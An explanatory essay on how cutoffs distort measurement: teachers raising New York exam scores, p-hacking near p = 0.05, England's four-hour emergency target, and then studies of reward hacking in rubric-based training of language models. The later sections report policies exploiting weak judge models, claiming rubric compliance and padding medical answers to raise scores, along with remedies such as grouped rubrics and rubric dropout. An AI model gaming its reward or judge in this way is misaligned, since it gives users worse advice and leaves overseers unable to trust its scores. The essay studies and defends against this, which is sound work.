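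Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used this method on New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. They first had to account for several causes of bumps other than manipulation. The Regents exams convert raw marks to a scale from 0 to 100, and sometimes two raw marks become the same final score. On a biology exam in June 2004, 1,820 pupils scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two raw marks converted to 77. Retakes can also create a bump, since pupils who fail may try again until they pass, so the researchers counted only first attempts.

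Honest re-marking was a more serious alternative explanation, because schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. The English exam provided a good check, because one extra essay mark usually added four points to the final score, which would raise a 61 to the pass mark of 65 but a 60 only to 64. If teachers had just been correcting errors, some of the 60s should have moved up and partly filled the gap at 64. But the gap at 64 was, if anything, larger than the gaps at the scores below it.

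### New York's near misses

Pupils in New York City needed at least 55 or 65 on exams in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the diploma and the year they entered high school. For most of the period from 2004 to 2010, teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the exams. Dee and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams from those years and estimated that teachers had raised 43.9% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a cutoff. The raised scores made up about 6% of all the exams. Andrews (2016), in an article for Stanford's education school, reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

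The practice nearly stopped when the state changed the marking rules. In 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state banned schools from re-marking papers because of their final score. The next year, some of the city's schools joined a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The table gives the estimated share of near misses that graders raised over the 65 cutoff.

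| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

This is much stronger evidence than a bump alone, because the pupils and the cutoff stayed broadly the same while the marking rules changed. But central marking came after the ban, so we don't know how well it would have worked by itself.

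Dee and colleagues think that many teachers simply wanted to spare pupils the consequences of barely failing. The data don't support the idea that schools were protecting their ratings. Teachers raised about 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city rating systems existed, and about 42% in the years when both were in force. Schools that had missed their federal targets raised no more of them than schools that had met them. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses partly for exam results, the rate was slightly lower where the bonus was available. A cutoff can therefore distort the record even when graders aren't rewarded for moving people over it.

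Raising scores had mixed results for pupils. Dee and colleagues compared how outcomes changed after the reforms for pupils near the cutoff and for pupils who scored higher. They estimate that a raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but reduced the chance of qualifying for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. When teachers stopped raising scores, more pupils near the cutoff retook the exam, and the share who reached 70 or more within two years rose by 9.6 points. Some of the pupils whose scores teachers raised would probably have learned more if they had failed, while others would have left school without a diploma.

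### Published results near p = 0.05

Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Significant results are usually easier to publish. A researcher who runs five independent tests of a treatment that does nothing has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result, and may report only that one. Trying different analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking.

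In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. They looked for unusually few results just short of the usual significance thresholds and unusually many just past them. The strength of this pattern varied greatly with the research method. It was strongest in studies using instrumental variables, which estimate a treatment's effect from an outside event that changes who gets the treatment. It was weaker but still marked in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in an affected and an unaffected group, and relatively weak in randomised trials.

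One possible reason is that instrumental variables give researchers more defensible choices, and so more chances to find a result that passes the cutoff. The top five journals did no better than the others, and Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that revisions requested by peer reviewers helped or that the problem was shrinking over time.

A surplus of published p-values just below 0.05 doesn't prove that anyone p-hacked. If every researcher ran one honest test and journals rejected the nonsignificant results, the published record would also have too few p-values above 0.05, and readers would still get a misleading picture.

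Rounding can also create a bump. Researchers often measure the strength of a published result by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, and a ratio above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If a paper reports an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is 2, just above the cutoff, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on the study, corrected for rounding and found that the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% cutoff disappeared for difference-in-differences studies but remained for instrumental variables. The results at the 1% and 10% cutoffs were largely unchanged. The main finding seems sound for instrumental variables, but the evidence against difference-in-differences studies is weaker than it first appeared.

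### Four hours in the emergency department

England's target for emergency departments looks like a typical crude cutoff. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and the government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Computer systems warned staff as patients approached the limit, and one medical student complained that a patient's name "lights up like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

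In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied 24.7 million emergency department visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving the department rose sharply just before four hours. There were no systematic records from before the four-hour target, so the economists estimated what would have happened without it by fitting a curve to waits of less than 180 minutes and more than 400 minutes.

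The results include some of the distortions that critics of targets would expect. Doctors admitted a larger share of patients to hospital, an increase of 4.6 percentage points, but the extra admissions brought no significant increase in treatment on the wards. Doctors seem to have admitted many of these patients to avoid exceeding the four-hour limit. Payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours waited longer, which suggests that staff prioritized the patients near the limit.

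But the target also shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Gruber and colleagues found little sign that hospitals had just recorded false times. Honestly recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and a check of the final digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

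The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that deaths within a year fell by 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. This is a reduction of only about 3%, smaller than the reduction at one month mainly because many more patients die within a year than within a month.

Shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably saved these lives. Waiting times and deaths fell more for patients with more severe conditions, but their admissions did not rise more than other patients'. On days when wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much as on other days.

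These estimates depend on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through before four hours were similar to those who still waited longer. The hurried patients' average age and predicted risk of death were about what we would expect if this were true. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. Several checks support this, but it is hard to be sure without earlier records.

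I find no good reason in these results to prefer a cutoff to a graded target, because the study compares the four-hour rule with having no incentive, not with a payment that falls slightly for every extra minute a patient waits. That payment might have saved as many lives with fewer pointless admissions, and it would still have given hospitals a reason to hurry for patients who had already waited five hours. But a simple rule that every nurse can remember also has advantages, and the four-hour target did a great deal of good despite its distortions.

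### Several lines, a sliding scale or a random line

One remedy is to make the reward depend less on a single point. For the tutoring example, the table shows how much a school gains on average from an hour of tutoring if it can earn up to $100 per pupil. With three cutoffs, each is worth a third of the money. With a random cutoff, the government picks the cutoff after the test, and every value between 40 and 80 is equally likely. The sliding payment is $1 per mark.

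| Pupil's average score | One cutoff at 60 | Cutoffs at 45, 60 and 75 | Random cutoff from 40 to 80 | Sliding payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $3.00 |
| 45 | $0.70 | $7.80 | $6.70 | $3.00 |
| 57 | $22.60 | $7.80 | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| 70 | $1.80 | $6.80 | $7.10 | $3.00 |
| 85 | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $3.00 |

Three cutoffs already remove most of the reason to favour the pupil at 57 over those at 45 and 70. The education research centre C-SAIL recommends judging schools with an index that has as many performance categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to the level they have reached. But each new cutoff is another point where scores can bunch. Some colleges and schools in New York also used scores of 75 and 85, and Dee and colleagues saw small bumps at those scores too.

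Only the sliding payment gives the school a reason to help the pupil at 30. But it also rewards a grader for adding a mark to any paper, and without a cutoff, nobody could detect this by looking for a cluster of scores just above it. Because every mark earns the same payment, schools may also focus on the pupils whose marks are easiest to raise, who aren't necessarily those who need the most help. And a sliding payment can't replace the verdict when the decision must be yes or no, such as whether to license a surgeon.

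The random cutoff treats similar people differently. A pupil who scores 70 would fail a quarter of the time, and one who scores 50 would pass a quarter of the time. This may be acceptable for dividing money among schools, because luck partly evens out over hundreds of pupils, but it would be very hard to defend to a pupil who lost a diploma that way.

Keeping a fixed cutoff secret avoids the lottery, but it works only on people who can't find out the cutoff. New York's pupils could hardly aim for exactly 65 because they didn't have the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. The bunching came from their teachers, who did. Secrecy also hurts honest people, who can't tell how much work is enough or easily challenge a mistake.

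### Human review near the line

Re-marking borderline papers can introduce a bias even if every marker is honest. Suppose the pass mark is 65, marking errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, true scores are evenly spread near the pass mark, and the second mark replaces the first. About 36% of papers that first got 63 would pass on a second marking, and about 45% of papers that first got 65 would fail. If the school re-marks only the fails, it corrects bad luck but not good luck, so the pass rate rises. New York's rule for maths and science had this flaw, and it also showed teachers exactly which papers needed another point.

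A fairer review would cover papers on both sides of the line and use markers who don't know the first score. This costs more, and some pupils would lose a pass they thought they had. Reviewers can also look at other evidence instead of re-marking the paper, as American courts must do when a prisoner's IQ score falls within the margin of error around 70. That takes much longer than a second marking, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be very serious.

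Markers from another school have no personal reason to help a particular pupil. They also don't know when a good pupil has had a bad day, which the pupil's own teacher might reasonably want to take into account. But New York's teachers used what they knew unevenly. They were less likely to turn a near miss into a pass for pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour, and the chance of a raised score ranged from about 24% at some schools to 56% at others.

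## What trained models do when rewarded for meeting yes-or-no criteria

Unlike New York's teachers, a language model in training usually isn't shown the marking scheme. But training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored higher, whether they scored higher because they were better or because they happened to suit the judge model.

When the reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts, each criterion met adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study mainly about medical advice, compares a correct decision about how urgently somebody needs care with a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't do reliably, while the reminder is easy. If each adds 0.1 to the reward, training that raises the chance of a correct decision from 40% to 50% raises the average reward by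 0.01. Training that raises the chance of the reminder from 20% to 100% raises it by 0.08.

Once an answer meets a criterion, the model gets no extra reward for meeting it more fully. Errors and padding do not reduce the reward either, unless the rubric has a criterion against them.

A policy can therefore raise its reward in at least three ways without giving better advice. It can barely meet a criterion, for example by listing three symptoms because the rubric requires at least three, when the patient needed to hear about a fourth. It can get the judge model to mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Or it can meet easy criteria, such as the reminder about water, instead of the one that matters.

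Strictly speaking, a model games the boundary only when it does just enough to meet a criterion, like a pupil who stops studying once a pass is certain. Satisfying a mistaken judge is more like having a 64 marked as a 65. Collecting easy criteria doesn't depend on a cutoff, since a model could also collect easy points from graded criteria.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often a policy gets credit for criteria it hasn't met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set twice with the same settings, once with a weak judge model (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

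Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel and were not used in training. On the model's answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and most of its errors were in the model's favour. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in each subject.

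Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and checked them against the panel:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

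Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate could rise even if the policy weren't getting better at fooling the judge. If the policy stopped changing, its answers would still vary from one check to the next, and the judge would newly credit some criteria by mistake. As real improvements run out, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which random mistakes alone wouldn't cause. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

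Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Most of the rejected credits seem to come from ordinary marking errors. The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 into types. In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some, such as two of three required symptoms. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left without required support. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

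The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to write more answers that trigger the judge's usual mistakes, without causing new kinds.

When an answer passes a criterion it only partly meets, the judge has made an error, because the grading instructions already required the answer to meet every part. These cases look the most like boundary-gaming, since the answers may come close to meeting the criterion. Splitting "recommends a scan and a blood test" into two criteria should prevent much of this, and so should partial credit.

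Some policies learn tricks that raise their scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that scored high by claiming to be correct or to comply with the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment in which researchers plant known biases in the judge so they can pinpoint when a policy starts to exploit them.

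Because the panel is expensive, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers when shown the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

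When shown the rubric, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, about twice the best score of the policy trained with the weak judge. The model could apparently meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were.

### Judging the same answers without the rubric

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault the rubric leaves out. To look for such faults, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

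The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This fits the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to accuracy or the avoidance of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

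The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the panel's preference for the untrained model. The panel had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That seems a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced.

The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The paper links the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. The rubrics can't explain the smaller decline in ratings, because the same policy wrote the answers to both sets of prompts and the judges saw no rubric.

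All these graders were models. In a separate check of individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. This makes the exploitation rates more credible, but it doesn't show whether doctors would share the panel's overall preferences.

### A baby with a fever

HealthBench has criteria specific to each conversation and 34 consensus criteria from physicians, which cover things like whether advice to seek emergency care is clear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the score on the conversation-specific criteria "rubric coverage" and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". The paper's 4-billion-parameter model was trained on other medical prompts and rubrics, with a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts as the reward, and the consensus criteria were used only for testing.

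Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of these requires any emergency referral to be concise enough not to distract the user from getting care.

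The researchers saw the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how each edit changed the training reward.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
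| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A policy scores higher if it deletes the key advice and names one more item. The score change from rephrasing is a rough estimate of the noise in the judge's marks, so partly satisfying a criterion gained very little.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both coverage and appropriateness, and no clinicians took part. Measured against physicians' labels on HealthBench, it scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On criteria about complex responses, it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. Appropriateness also fell when two other models judged it, from 78.0 to 69.8 with one and from 33.7 to 14.4 with the other. The decline therefore seems fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

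The effect of training also depends on the task. The researchers compared models trained in different subjects using four general criteria, such as whether an answer avoids repetition. Training lowered the score on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why the writing score rose.

### Criteria that must hold together

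The remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, called ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

g = 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group, and 0 if not

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here W is the total weight of the criteria in a group, and k is the number of groups. Within a group, this is the rule that requires every criterion to be met, so the reminder about water can't make up for leaving out the ambulance. The reward is still a sum across groups.

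Under the grouped rule, meeting a criterion adds to the reward only if the response also meets every other criterion in its group. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, meeting one always adds a quarter of the group's weight under a weighted sum. Under the grouped rule, if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, independently, meeting the fourth adds only an eighth of the group's weight on average. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds almost three quarters. The grouped rule therefore favours completing a group over meeting scattered criteria.

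ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it combined 32 criteria into four groups. An answer fails the group about recognising an emergency if it presents the situation as not urgent, whatever else it contains.

The table compares the 4-billion-parameter policies, with each trained result averaged over three runs.

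| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights (critical criteria tripled) | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rating from 1 to 10, judge reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

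ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. Grouping alone, with the wording and the yes-or-no verdicts unchanged, recovers 8.9 points. Shorter answers recover almost nothing, so length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss.

A single graded rating did as well as ProRubric, but allowing four grades per group made no real difference. This suggests that the avoidable damage in this experiment came less from having too few grades than from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results, which loses the trade-off between criteria.

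One extra criterion helped about as much as grouping. To meet it, a response had to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding this criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is so close to what the test measures. Still, adding such a criterion seems like a sensible first step for developers who want appropriate answers.

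None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Training the model to imitate good answers gave a score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Each of those good answers was the best of six according to a rubric, so a rubric may be safe for choosing among a few answers even when hundreds of steps of training against it do harm.

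### Looking for answers just over the line

Strict boundary-gaming would mean writing answers that do just enough to meet each criterion. The clearest sign of it in these studies is the 7.3 points for naming an item without analysing it, because a mention is enough to meet a criterion that asks only for a mention. But that experiment tested the reward, and did not measure how often the trained policy's answers named items without analysing them.

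Other evidence shows that yes-or-no rubrics stop distinguishing between high-quality answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric scores with a judge model's preferences between two answers. The answer the judge preferred also had the higher rubric score in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors.

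Zhang and colleagues then had a language model compare two high-scoring answers and write criteria that separated them. One criterion required the answer to say that a patient with serious symptoms needed urgent imaging. Repeating this with several pairs raised agreement on the stronger model's answers to between 48% and 49%. In long training runs, rubrics refined on varied, high-quality answers also delayed the policy's decline.

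When answers get the same score, the tie removes the incentive to improve, but it doesn't push quality down toward the cutoff. Late in one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers got full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so only a length penalty or another part of the reward could separate them.

Researchers could borrow the bunching method to detect boundary-gaming directly. They would grade how fully each answer meets each criterion, then check whether answers pile up just above the judge's cutoff as training goes on. The verdicts alone can't show this because, as Cole proved, scores can move toward a cutoff without changing any verdict. Neither medical study ran such a test, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from boundary-gaming. The studies give much better evidence that policies exploit mistaken judges and incomplete rubrics.

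### Dropping criteria at random

Training on rubrics can also teach useful skills. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model improved on four mathematics and science tests that didn't come from those documents. These tests have answer keys, so learning to get high scores from the training judge would not have been enough to improve on them.

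Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Within a single run, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

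Their remedy is to leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The reward is still the weighted share of criteria met, calculated on those that remain. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria in a given step, so the comparison between them is fair. The method resembles the random cutoff for schools, but without the risk of denying a pupil a diploma by chance.

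The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline. A developer who could check with the stronger judge and stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropping criteria. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and each setting had only one run.

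Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout makes narrow exploits less reliable. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the average for their prompt, the first because of a single criterion and the second because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn more easily from a lead spread across several criteria, though the researchers present this only as an intuition.

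Near-duplicate criteria can weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently, in both subjects and at every model size. Giving extra weight to criteria on which a policy's answers differed did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a medical score of 27.0% late in training.

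The three studies of declining answers support each other less than they might seem to, because all of them trained fairly small Qwen models and relied mainly on RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. The results might differ with larger models or rubrics written by experts.

### Graded rewards can fail too

Researchers first measured this kind of decline carefully in reward models, which give continuous scores. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judges, and the researchers used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. As they optimised answers for the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

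Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality. Suppose answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent bell-curve error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will score about 4.6 above average. Only half of that is quality, but the answer is still much better than average, and choosing from more answers would improve it further. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a reward that is too high by a constant, which still ranks every answer correctly. Quality falls when optimisation leads to answers whose scoring errors grow faster than their quality, such as long answers that a judge overrates.

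More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, M, and on how far the policy may move from the original model, K:

gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

If K is the larger of the two, letting the policy move further adds little and risks a decline. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used a large reward model in place of people.

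The reward models in both experiments gave graded scores, but they had learned from verdicts about which of two answers was better. Training on graded labels instead might not solve the problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to predict an expert model's numerical scores and updated it throughout training, but the policy still over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly harder to over-optimise, so the reasons for a score may help more than extra grades do.

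Graded rewards have an advantage on hard problems. If every attempt fails, a yes-or-no reward gives them all zero, while a graded one can favour the attempt that came closest. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the benefit depends on how closely the measure matches the real goal. If the right answer to a sum is 42, a reward for getting close would give 41 nearly full marks, even if the method was completely wrong.
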